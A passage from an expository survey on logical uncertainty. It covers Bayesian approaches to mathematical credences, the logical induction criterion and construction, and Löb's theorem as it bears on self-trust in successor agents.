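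MacFie judges methods of assigning credences by their average performance on a class of questions, subject to a limit on running time, because the best credence in any single mathematical claim is simply its truth value (1 or 0). One measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, so lower is better. If a tenth of the digits tested are 7s, a method that always gives "this digit is a 7" a credence of 0.1 averages 0.09. Always answering 0 scores 0.10, and always answering 1/2 scores 0.25. The score favors the sensible mathematician, but the ranking depends on which questions are in the test. The approach also excludes sentences that nobody can prove or refute, since a bet on them would never pay out.

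Another approach places stronger requirements on a reasoning program's credences while they are still converging to coherent ones. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a reasoner could give a sentence arbitrary credences until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Their stronger condition applies when a second program can list sentences in polynomial time. Suppose it lists them in triples, and for each triple arithmetic can prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true, though not necessarily which one. The sum of the reasoner's credences in the nth triple at stage n must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by that stage.

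The reasoner therefore has to learn the pattern before it can check the cases. For the nth digit of π, the sum of its credences in the ten possible values must approach 1, but none of the conditions involves how often each digit has come up before. The conditions also don't limit the time needed to calculate a credence, which may grow exponentially with n or faster.

### Learning that a theory entails the evidence

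Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about science. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But a Bayesian who is already certain of the evidence cannot raise any credence by updating on it. Einstein had learned a logical fact, that his theory entails the shift, and a coherent reasoner would have known that from the beginning.

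Garber treats "T entails E" as a new basic sentence, so a reasoner can give it a credence of 0.3 and later learn that it is true. An extra rule connects the sentence to its meaning by requiring anyone certain of both T and "T entails E" to be certain of E. The reasoner's credences obey the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the Dutch book argument still applies to them. One objection is that the reasoner must still recognise every tautology, which no known method does efficiently.

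A reasoner that updates on proofs as they arrive may also be easy to manipulate, as *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues, because someone can shift its credences by choosing which correct proofs to show it. Suppose a mathematician gives A a credence of 1/2, and also gives 1/2 to B, an unrelated theorem that she hasn't recognised as one. Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". When someone shows her the proof of this implication, she rules out the case in which A is true and B false, and her credence in A falls to 1/3. Repeating this with new theorems lowers it to 1/5, then to 1/9, and after ten proofs to about 1 in 1,000. Showing her proofs that other sentences imply A can push it back up.

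Any computable reasoner fails to recognise infinitely many theorems. If its credence in every theorem were clearly above 1/2, it could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. It models sentences as being drawn at random, one after another. Each sentence has a fixed positive chance of being drawn, and any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic is skipped. The mathematician treats each new proof as the next draw. Unless the earlier draws have refuted A, its chance of being drawn next is at least its original chance, so no choice of proofs can push her credence in A below that level. Her credences also converge to coherent ones. But a long sentence's original chance may be tiny, so the prior limits manipulation without ensuring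 sensible credences before they converge.

### Worlds where logic fails

Logicians have also changed the possible worlds over which a reasoner spreads its probability. Halpern and Pucella compare several such approaches in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In an *awareness* model, an agent knows a sentence only if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she considers possible. In an *impossible-worlds* model, she may also consider worlds in which a tautology is false or a sentence and its negation are both true. The two models can represent the same states of knowledge, provided that an agent is allowed to consider no ordinary world possible, but they can no longer represent all the same states once probability is added.

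Awareness models keep every axiom of probability, so logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability, whether or not the agent notices the equivalence. The Dutch book argument still applies in full, but the problem of logical omniscience remains for credences. Allowing impossible worlds removes the problem, but leaves only the rule that credences lie between 0 and 1. An agent who gives a weight of 0.4 to a world where it both rains and doesn't rain may have credences in rain and no rain that add up to 1.4. She would pay $1.40 for a pair of bets that returns $1 in total. A modeller can exclude such worlds, but must then decide which logical mistakes a reasonable person may make, which was the original question.

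*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo 2026) develops a model related to the awareness model and illustrates it with an example adapted from Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England knew whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore ignorant of the sentence that England could avoid war with France and either could or could not avoid nuclear war with it, although this is logically equivalent to the sentence that England could avoid war with France. The model gives a good account of ignorance that comes from lacking a concept. But it does not allow anyone who grasps the subject of a logical truth to be ignorant of it, so it does not explain the ignorance of someone who wonders about a digit of π and has all the necessary concepts.

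### Degrees of incoherence

Julia Staffel keeps coherence as the ideal and asks how far a reasoner is from it. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo each voted yes or no, and a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 that Ann and Ben disagreed, 0.9 that Ben and Cleo disagreed, and 0.9 that Ann and Cleo disagreed. Any two of these credences are compatible, but all three together are incoherent, because at most two of the pairs can have disagreed. A bookmaker can sell the reasoner a $1 bet on each claim for 90 cents, collecting $2.70 and paying out at most $2. The bookmaker is guaranteed a profit of at least 70 cents on total stakes of $3, or about 23 cents per dollar staked.

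The nearest coherent credences are 2/3 each, which also differ from 0.9 by about 0.23. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof of the known theorem that explains this match. When credences are made coherent with the largest single change kept as small as possible, that change always equals the largest guaranteed profit per unit of stakes.

Becoming more coherent also improves accuracy. If exactly two of the claims are true, lowering each credence from 0.9 to 2/3 reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.83 to 0.67. If all three people voted the same way, the sum falls from 2.43 to 1.33. Moving part of the way also improves accuracy in every case, so a reasoner who will never be coherent still has a reason to get closer. Getting closer also reduces the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book with fixed stakes.

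But the measure works badly for mathematics. A reasoner who gives 0.1 to each possible value of a remote digit of π is 0.9 away from coherence, because the only coherent credence in the true value is 1. Someone who becomes certain of a value for no reason and happens to be right is perfectly coherent. For sentences that arithmetic can prove or refute, incoherence is the same as inaccuracy, so the measure can't distinguish good reasoning from luck.

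A less knowledgeable bookmaker gives a fairer measure. Dragonevskiy allows bets on at most k sentences connected by simple logical rules, and for a fixed k a program can check for such Dutch books in polynomial time. With k = 2 the bookmaker finds no bets that guarantee a loss from the credences about the three voters, but with k = 3 it finds bets that guarantee the whole loss. Logical inductors use a similar idea, limiting the bookmaker to polynomial-time strategies.

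Dragonevskiy tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that a bookmaker could guarantee profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting against them on negations and on the same question in different formats. In a later experiment, a model of the largest size showed almost no incoherence but was almost certain of most of its answers. Overconfidence can therefore make a model appear coherent against a limited bookmaker too.

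### Whether the ideal binds anyone

Philosophers disagree about whether a standard that nobody can meet applies to anybody. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the dispute through two recent papers. Jennifer Carr defends the ideal. A theory for limited reasoners has to decide which limitations count as excuses. Most excuse a small memory but not implicit bias or delusional thinking, and Carr argues that only convention separates the two groups. David Thorstad replies that the line falls between a reasoner's fixed architecture and everything else. The capacity of working memory is fixed, for example, but its current contents are not. Thorstad's theory also respects the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Carr accepts that ideal epistemology violates it.

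A defender of the ideal can use Staffel's measure to rank a careful planner above someone who relies on horoscopes, which answers Lopez-Wild's complaint that the ideal makes the two equally irrational. The complaint is harder to answer in mathematics, where the measure can rank a lucky guesser above a careful reasoner.

Lopez-Wild proposes a middle position based on computable analysis, the study of which operations on real numbers, functions and probability measures a program can carry out to any requested precision. The theory sets no limits on time or memory, so its norms are the same for everyone. But no real agent is obliged to satisfy a norm that no program can satisfy.

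This standard doesn't require anyone to hold coherent credences over all the sentences of arithmetic. It is still very demanding, because a program with enough time can check any finite list of propositional credences for coherence. An agent facing 10^30 combinations of facts "can" be coherent in this sense, although no person could finish the check.

The proposal's main result concerns a dispute about infinite lotteries. De Finetti thought a person could reasonably consider every whole number equally likely to win. Each number then has credence 0, while the credence that some number wins is 1. These credences are *finitely additive*, since they add up correctly for any finite collection of exclusive possibilities, but not *countably additive*, since infinitely many zeros add up to 0 rather than 1. A bookmaker could ask this person for a free bet on every number and be certain to win. *Beyond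 finite additivity* explains that de Finetti avoided this objection by counting only finite sets of bets as Dutch books.

Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute credences that are finitely but not countably additive, under standard assumptions about how the program receives its input. For the lottery, the program reads an endless list of facts about a set of numbers and must estimate the credence that the winner is in it. If the set contains every number, the program must eventually output an estimate near 1. By then it has learned only that the set contains, say, the numbers from 1 to m. The rest of the list could still rule out every other number, which would make the correct credence 0. Lopez-Wild concludes that a bounded agent's credences must be countably additive if they are coherent.

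This conclusion depends on the form of the input. People usually describe an infinite set with a finite phrase, such as "every number except 3 and 8". A program can compute the lottery's credences if it handles only sets that are finite or leave out finitely many numbers, and each set comes with a label for its type. It reads the label and answers 0 for a finite set and 1 for any other. Lopez-Wild defends the original form of input as the most common choice in mathematics, but a bounded agent that works with finite descriptions can still believe in de Finetti's lottery.

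## Logical induction

Coherence protects a reasoner against every possible bookmaker, including one who has already proved every theorem, so no program can be coherent about arithmetic. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, requires only that a bookmaker with modest computing power, who risks a limited amount of money, cannot win an unlimited amount. The paper calls a reasoner that meets this standard a logical inductor. It lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their standard around just two of these, computability and resistance to such bookmakers, and ten of the others turned out to follow.

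### Markets, deductive processes and traders

The reasoner's beliefs are prices. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of A is 0.7, the reasoner will buy or sell any number of these shares at 70 cents each. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, and so on, one for each day, and P_n(A) is the price of A on day n.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

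A *world* labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and labels as true every sentence published by day n. Some plausible worlds are impossible, but nobody has yet published the proof that rules them out.

A *trader* issues an order each day that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must be efficient, meaning that it writes its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The order must also be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in prices changes it only slightly.

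Let T_i(A) be the number of shares of A that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. After day n, its holdings in a world W are worth

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_A T_i(A)\,\big(W(A)-P_i(A)\big),$$

where W(A) is 1 if A is true in W and 0 otherwise. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market can satisfy it and still lose money to a trader, as long as the total loss is limited.

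### Two exclusive sentences at 0.7 each

Suppose A and B cannot both be true, but a market prices each at $0.70 every day. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40 a day.

| | Both true | Exactly one true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid out on the day's shares | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Trader's gain for the day | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

If the deductive process publishes "A and B are not both true" on day 10, a world where both are true is plausible for the first nine days. In that world, the trader is down $5.40 after day 9. From day 10 on, the worst plausible outcome is a gain of 40 cents for every day of trading, including the first nine. The trader's holdings are worth at least $4 after day 10 and at least $40 after day 100, so it exploits the market. The strategy doesn't require knowing whether A or B is true, and the deductive process may never settle either.

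A continuous version of the trader sells s shares of each sentence, where s is the amount by which the two prices add up to more than 1. If both prices are 0.7, s is 0.4, and the trader collects 56 cents and pays out at most 40, a gain of at least 16 cents. In general, it gains at least s² a day once the proof is available. Under the criterion, the sum of s² over all days must therefore be finite. The two prices can add up to more than 1.1 on only finitely many days, but the criterion sets no limit on how many.

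### Why traders must be efficient and continuous

Without the time limit on traders, no program could satisfy the criterion, by a version of Putnam's argument. For any computable market, let Q_n be the sentence "the price of Q_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can calculate the market's price in advance and so determine whether Q_n is true. It buys a share for less than 50 cents if Q_n is true, and sells one for at least 50 cents if Q_n is false. Either way it eventually gains about 50 cents or more, and if it waits for each result before trading again, it never risks more than $1. An efficient trader can't use this strategy if the prices take more than polynomial time to calculate. It could if they took only polynomial time, so no logical inductor can calculate its prices in polynomial time.

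The same sentence shows why orders must be continuous. A fast trader can't calculate the price in advance, but it can read the posted price. If it could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, it would win at any price. A continuous order can't jump from buying to selling, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must order nothing at some price in between. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

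### The construction

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. It has three parts.

The first part sets prices against a single trader. Start with any price list p, raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, lower it by the number it would sell, and keep the result between 0 and 1:

$$p'(A)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(A)+T(A))\big).$$

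Because orders are continuous, this adjustment is a continuous map from price lists to price lists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm can't always calculate such prices exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

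The second part gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If an order could push the trader's total losses above b dollars in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. A trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world can never trade again.

The third part combines all efficient traders into one. Whether a program runs in polynomial time is undecidable, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program at the polynomial's time limit. Trader k joins on day k. The algorithm runs one copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3, ..., and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The first part then uses the sum of these orders to set the day's prices.

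In a simplified example, two traders have equal weight, and the deductive process has published that A and B are exclusive. An optimist buys 0.7 − p shares of each sentence at price p, and the exclusivity trader from the last example sells 2p − 1 shares of each. Their orders cancel when p is about 0.567. At that price, the optimist buys 0.133 shares of each sentence for a total of 15 cents, and it loses the full amount in a world where both are false. With a budget of $1, it can afford this for six days and part of a seventh. After that, only the exclusivity trader remains, and the algorithm has to choose prices that add up to at most 1.

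The proof that no trader exploits the resulting market compares gains and losses. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, because the first part sets prices against it. All the budgeted copies together can lose at most $2 after weighting. If G is the gain of trader k with budget b, then 2^(−k−b)·G − 2 is less than 1, so

$$G<3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

This bound is finite, so the trader does not exploit the market, but it may be very large. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, it is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. At 16 cents a day, a trader would need about 5 × 10^31 days to reach it, while one that doubled its order every day after the proof of exclusivity would need about 106 days. How quickly the market corrects an error therefore depends on how aggressively some trader bets against the error and how early that trader appears on the list.

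### Running time

The paper gives no running time for the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The search for prices is very slow. If the day's orders mention 100 sentences, there are about 10^200 ways to price them to the nearest cent, and checking one of these price lists directly can require going through 2^100 combinations of true and false.

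Combining the traders need not be the slow part of logical induction. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) studies a simpler kind of betting, on the successive symbols of a sequence. No polynomial-time strategy wins on every sequence where some polynomial-time strategy wins, but a single strategy taking about t(n)·n log n steps can match every strategy that takes at most t(n) steps. Matching all polynomial-time strategies at once requires quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. These bets are settled immediately and need no shared price, whereas a logical inductor must find prices that balance all its traders' orders, and many of their bets stay open for a very long time.

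### What follows from the criterion

The next table gives the main theorems. An "efficient list" is a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … for which a program can write φ_n in time polynomial in n, even if finding a proof of φ_n would take far longer.

| Theorem | What it guarantees | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence approaches some value P_∞ | In the limit |
| Coherence | The values P_∞ obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem | In the limit |
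| Provable patterns | For an efficient list of theorems, P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 | Within any chosen error, from some unknown day on |
| Logical relationships | If exactly one sentence in each group on an efficient list is true, the nth group's prices on day n approach a total of 1 | Within any chosen error, from some unknown day on |
| Calibration | Among provable or refutable sentences priced near p, the share of true ones approaches about p, if it settles at all | Over an infinite sequence of sentences |
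| Apparent randomness | If a fraction p of an efficient list is true and no efficient rule predicts which, P_n(φ_n) approaches p | Within any chosen error, from some unknown day on |
| Non-dogmatism | A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a value P_∞ strictly between 0 and 1 | In the limit |

Each proof constructs a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. For example, if a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, earning $0.20 per cycle. It could do this without predicting when the price would turn, as long as it limited its risk by never holding more than one share.

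### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The deductive process can prove it for each input n by running the program. Suppose that proof appears only after 10^n days. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth case on day n must still approach 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

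A trader enforces this by buying a share whenever the price for the day's case is below 0.99, waiting for the proof, and then buying another. It gains at least a cent each time, and its total gain has no limit. But with proofs this slow, the trader may have to wait 10^n days between trades, so a market could underprice such cases for an extremely long time before losing much.

The market never becomes certain that "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input", because the axioms don't prove this general law and non-dogmatism therefore keeps its price below 1 in the limit. Logical inductors thus avoid the impossibility result of Sawin and Demski, who showed that no program can become certain of every such law without misjudging other true sentences.

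The market also learns logical relationships between sentences whose truth it can't determine. If exactly three of every seven sentences on a list are true, the seven prices approach a total of 3, even if nobody can tell which three. The same holds for any linear inequalities between truth values, as long as a program can generate the inequalities efficiently. Inductive coherence, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier that year, is a much weaker requirement that covers groups of three sentences.

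### Digits of π and calibration

Garrabrant and colleagues' formal example for the theorem on apparent randomness is the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already too large to write out. For large n, nobody can calculate the digit by day n, so the sentence should have a price of about 0.1. They often illustrate the theorem with the nth digit instead, but an efficient trader can calculate that digit by day n, so the market must learn to price that sentence near 1 or near 0 on that day.

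For these digits, the theorem assumes, but does not prove, that any efficient rule for selecting sentences from the list, even one that uses market prices, picks true ones a tenth of the time. If the price kept falling to 0.08 or below, a trader could buy a share each time. A tenth of the shares would pay $1, so the trader would earn at least 2 cents per share on average. The price therefore stays near 0.1 when a sentence first comes up, and moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known.

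A forecaster can easily fake calibration by pricing some certain truths at 0.8 to offset errors elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem. If an efficient rule selects infinitely many provable or refutable sentences from the list, and the share that are true converges, the average difference between their prices and truth values approaches zero. A trader who found a lasting bias could profit from it.

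If the share of true sentences never settles, the average difference between price and truth value only has to come close to zero infinitely often. Suppose a list contains groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true if a particular, very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Until someone knows the digit, 0.5 is a sensible price for each sentence in the group. But after a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 0.5 will have been true. The average difference does go to zero if the selected sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the market has to price the next.

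### Sentences that nobody can settle

Non-dogmatism has a simple proof. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards 0 although the axioms don't refute it. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total, but it collects an unlimited number of shares. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's possible gain is unlimited.

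The minimum limiting price depends on how hard the sentence is to describe. If a program of κ bits can print the sentence and the axioms don't refute it, then P_∞ is at least C·2^(−κ) for some positive constant C. Another version of the theorem guarantees a positive probability that all the axioms in a set hold together, for any consistent set that a program can list, including infinite sets such as the axioms of standard set theory. Positive probabilities for the individual axioms would not be enough, because if the market treated infinitely many axioms as independent and gave each a probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them hold would be zero.

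A logical inductor can incorporate a new axiom B by dividing prices, much as a Bayesian updates on evidence. The price of A given B on day n is P_n(A and B)/P_n(B), capped at 100%, and the resulting market is a logical inductor for the axioms extended by B. The cap is needed because the market may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. It might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent, which would otherwise make the conditional probability 1,200%.

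### How the limit dominates Solomonoff's prior

A logical inductor can also predict data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms don't mention, and read b_i as "the ith symbol of the data is a 1". Each string x then corresponds to a sentence. For the string 01, for instance, it is "not b₁, and b₂". Let P_∞(x) be the limiting price of that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every string x,

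$$P_\infty(x)\ \ge\ C\cdot M(x),$$

where M is Solomonoff's prior. The log loss of P_∞ thus exceeds that of M by at most a constant, and P_∞ inherits M's regret bounds up to that constant.

Suppose no such constant existed. Then for every k there would be a string x_k with a limiting price below 2^(−k)·M(x_k). A trader can approach M(x_k) from below by running programs. It waits until the price is below 2^(−k)·m, where m is the part of M(x_k) it has confirmed, and then buys 1/m shares. This costs less than 2^(−k) dollars, so its purchases cost less than $1 in total. Now consider a sequence drawn at random from M, with any probability that M loses assigned to arbitrary continuations. The sequence begins with x_k with probability at least m, and the shares then pay 1/m dollars, so each purchase pays at least $1 on average. After K purchases the average payoff is at least K dollars, so the shares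 pay at least that much on some sequence. The axioms don't mention these symbols, so every sequence remains plausible and the trader exploits the market.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sequences that encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, with a 1 for each accepted sentence and a 0 for each rejected one. A program can list the conditions that such a sequence must meet, so P_∞ gives the set of these sequences a positive probability. M gives the set probability zero, because a machine running on coin flips cannot have a positive chance of printing such a sequence.

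The logical induction algorithm is consistent with Putnam's argument because only the limit of its prices, P_∞, has dominance, and P_∞ is not computable. Each day's prices are computable, so if we stop the market on any day and use its prices as a predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence on which that predictor fails. P_∞ is only limit-computable, like M's predictions and Wyeth's mixture of computable measures. Putnam's argument also applies to limit-computable predictors, so some other limit-computable predictor beats P_∞ by an unlimited margin on some sequence.

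According to Mercier and colleagues, Putnam held that an inductive logic should have a language rich enough for empirical science and probabilities accessible enough for a learning machine to use. A logical inductor has a rich language and probabilities that a machine can calculate, but those probabilities become coherent only in the limit.

### What the theorems leave out

Theorems about the price of the nth sentence on day n constrain beliefs long before any proof is found. This partly answers Mercier and colleagues' complaint about coherence that holds only in the limit, but the theorems don't show how soon the prices come close to the right values.

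No program can calculate, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε if it is a theorem. If one could, we could decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, which no program can do. For any given sentence, we would run two searches at once, one for a proof and one for an ε and a day later than the calculated one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds.

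The criterion also guarantees nothing about any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to 0 for the first billion years, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. An engineer who wanted reliable beliefs by a deadline would need a bound for a particular algorithm and a particular set of traders. The bound 3·2^(k+b) is specific in this way, but it limits a trader's winnings, not the error in any one price.

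The algorithm also uses its computing time inefficiently. It finds patterns by trying every efficient trader, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one question. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would have to wait while the algorithm assigned probabilities to the unrelated sentences that its traders mention. Deciding what to think about requires weighing a computation's expected benefit against the resources it uses, and the criterion includes neither.

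Logical induction also doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning from false assumptions. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves with certain unusual properties. After the proof appeared, anything followed from assuming the theorem false. A logical inductor may give sensible conditional prices before it finds a proof, because it still has to allow for both possibilities. But the price of a refuted sentence goes to 0, and no theorem guarantees that prices conditional on that sentence are reasonable along the way. This matters for an agent that compares its options by estimating what would happen if its program produced outputs that it will not in fact produce.

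Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which is also unusable in practice but inspired methods that combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones. A trader in a logical inductor can help correct the market without predicting anything, for example by trading whenever a sentence and its double negation have different prices, regardless of what the sentence means. The construction also works with other classes of traders. Linear-time traders, for example, produce a weaker inductor that may be faster. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing the idea on a limited subject with very fast traders, using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find the prices. The theorems would not automatically apply to such a system, because its traders could make unlimited profits if the approximation often missed the fixed point.

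*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still uses the criterion in its original form. It presents the criterion as one way to reason about unproved statements and applies it to games between programs that can read each other's code. In one such game, a program cooperates only if it finds a proof within its time limit that its opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor could instead set a price for "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continues. If the program meets a long series of opponents that an efficient program can list, the theorems guarantee that these prices eventually become well calibrated in the senses described above. The theorems guarantee nothing about the price when the program has to move in a single game against an unfamiliar opponent.

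## Trust in one's own later reasoning

Anyone who keeps thinking about a hard problem will later hold beliefs that rest on more computation than today's. Self-trust means expecting those later beliefs to be right and deferring to them now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated this as an exact rule in 1984, the *reflection principle*. If c₀ gives a person's credences today and c₁ gives the ones they will have tomorrow, then for every claim A and every number p,

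$$c_0(A\mid c_1(A)=p)=p.$$

For example, on the supposition that you will give rain a credence of 0.6 tomorrow, you should give it 0.6 today.

### Why an ideal Bayesian trusts itself

Suppose a Bayesian will read a weather forecast tonight, which will be either "wet" or "dry". Her credence in rain is 0.6 given a wet forecast and 0.1 given a dry one. She knows that she will update on the forecast, so "my credence in rain will be 0.6" and "the forecast will be wet" describe the same event for her. Her credence in rain given that event is 0.6, as the principle requires. If several forecasts would each lead her to 0.6, her credence in rain given that one of them arrives is an average of 0.6s, which is 0.6.

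Her present credence in rain is also the probability-weighted average of her possible later ones, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today.

This argument assumes that the Bayesian will respond to evidence by updating on it. That assumption fails for someone who plans to drink heavily tonight, so they should not defer now to their later confidence that they can drive. More computing power would not help in that case. It does matter for the argument's other assumption, that the Bayesian already knows what credence each piece of evidence would lead to.

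Suppose a mathematician with bounded computation has a credence of 0.1 that a remote digit of π is 7, and a program will calculate the digit overnight. By morning her credence will be 0 or 1. The proof of the reflection principle doesn't apply to her, because it assumes coherent credences and a coherent reasoner's credence would already be 0 or 1. Deferring to the program's answer still seems sensible, but it needs a different justification.

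### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

The most direct justification for trusting one's later reasoning would be a proof that one's own reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that reasoners who rely on formal proofs cannot have such a proof. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □A mean "T proves A". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when it already proves A.

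The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves to be equivalent to "□L → A".

1. If T proves L, then it also proves □L → A. It can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore A. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □A.
2. Suppose that T also proves □A → A. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → A.
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
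4. T can check this proof, so it proves □L. By step 2, it proves A.

If A is the sentence "0 = 1", the theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-improving agents, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can easily prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". But it also has to prove that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved the implication for every action, it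 would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent could check each of the successor's proofs itself, but then it would gain little from having a faster successor. It could also give the successor a weaker system whose reliability T can prove. The successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system. An agent that starts with 100 systems, each able to prove the next one reliable, can approve at most 100 generations this way.

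### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A logical inductor can become confident in a proof system T without proving it reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows as fast as the Ackermann function.

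A logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent systems, so it does not achieve this simply by assuming that every system is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. If an efficient program lists inconsistent systems, the price on day n of "the nth system is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n. The price of "T has no contradiction of any length" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain of this claim, which T cannot prove.

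The inductor also learns what its own prices are. Suppose that φ₁, φ₂, … is an efficient list of sentences and that the price of φ_n on day n is always 0.75. Then the price on day n of "today's price of φ_n is above 0.7" approaches 1. It would approach 0 if the price of φ_n were always 0.65. The *introspection theorem* guarantees this for any efficiently listed intervals, except when a price is within a small margin of an endpoint, and that margin can shrink to zero over time.

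That exception is needed because of sentences such as Q_n, "my price for Q_n on day n is below one half". A reasoner that knew its credences exactly could not have a coherent credence in such a sentence. If its credence were below one half, it would know Q_n was true and should assign it 1. If its credence were one half or more, it would know Q_n was false and should assign it 0.

Traders push a logical inductor's price for Q_n towards exactly one half. Suppose the price were 0.4 or lower on infinitely many days. On each of those days, Q_n would be true. A trader could buy a share for at most 40 cents, wait until the deductive process had calculated that day's price, and collect $1. By waiting for each result before buying again, it would risk only 40 cents at a time while its total gains grew without limit. If the price were 0.6 or higher on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares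 in the same way. The argument also works for 0.499 and 0.501, so the price must approach 0.5. (A trader's orders must be continuous, so it phases them out gradually as the price nears 0.5.)

Whether Q_n is true then depends on digits of the price that are too fine for traders to act on. After day n, anyone who calculates the price precisely enough knows the answer, and the price of Q_n moves to 0 or 1. The same theorem covers other thresholds. If the sentence is "my price for this sentence today is below 0.8", the price approaches 0.8. The price must appear to fall just below 0.8 about four times in five, because otherwise an efficient trader could find a bias.

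### Deferring to later prices

Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the inductor's price for φ_n on day n approaches its expectation, on day n, of the price on day f(n). If the inductor learns that the later price will be high, it raises the price now.

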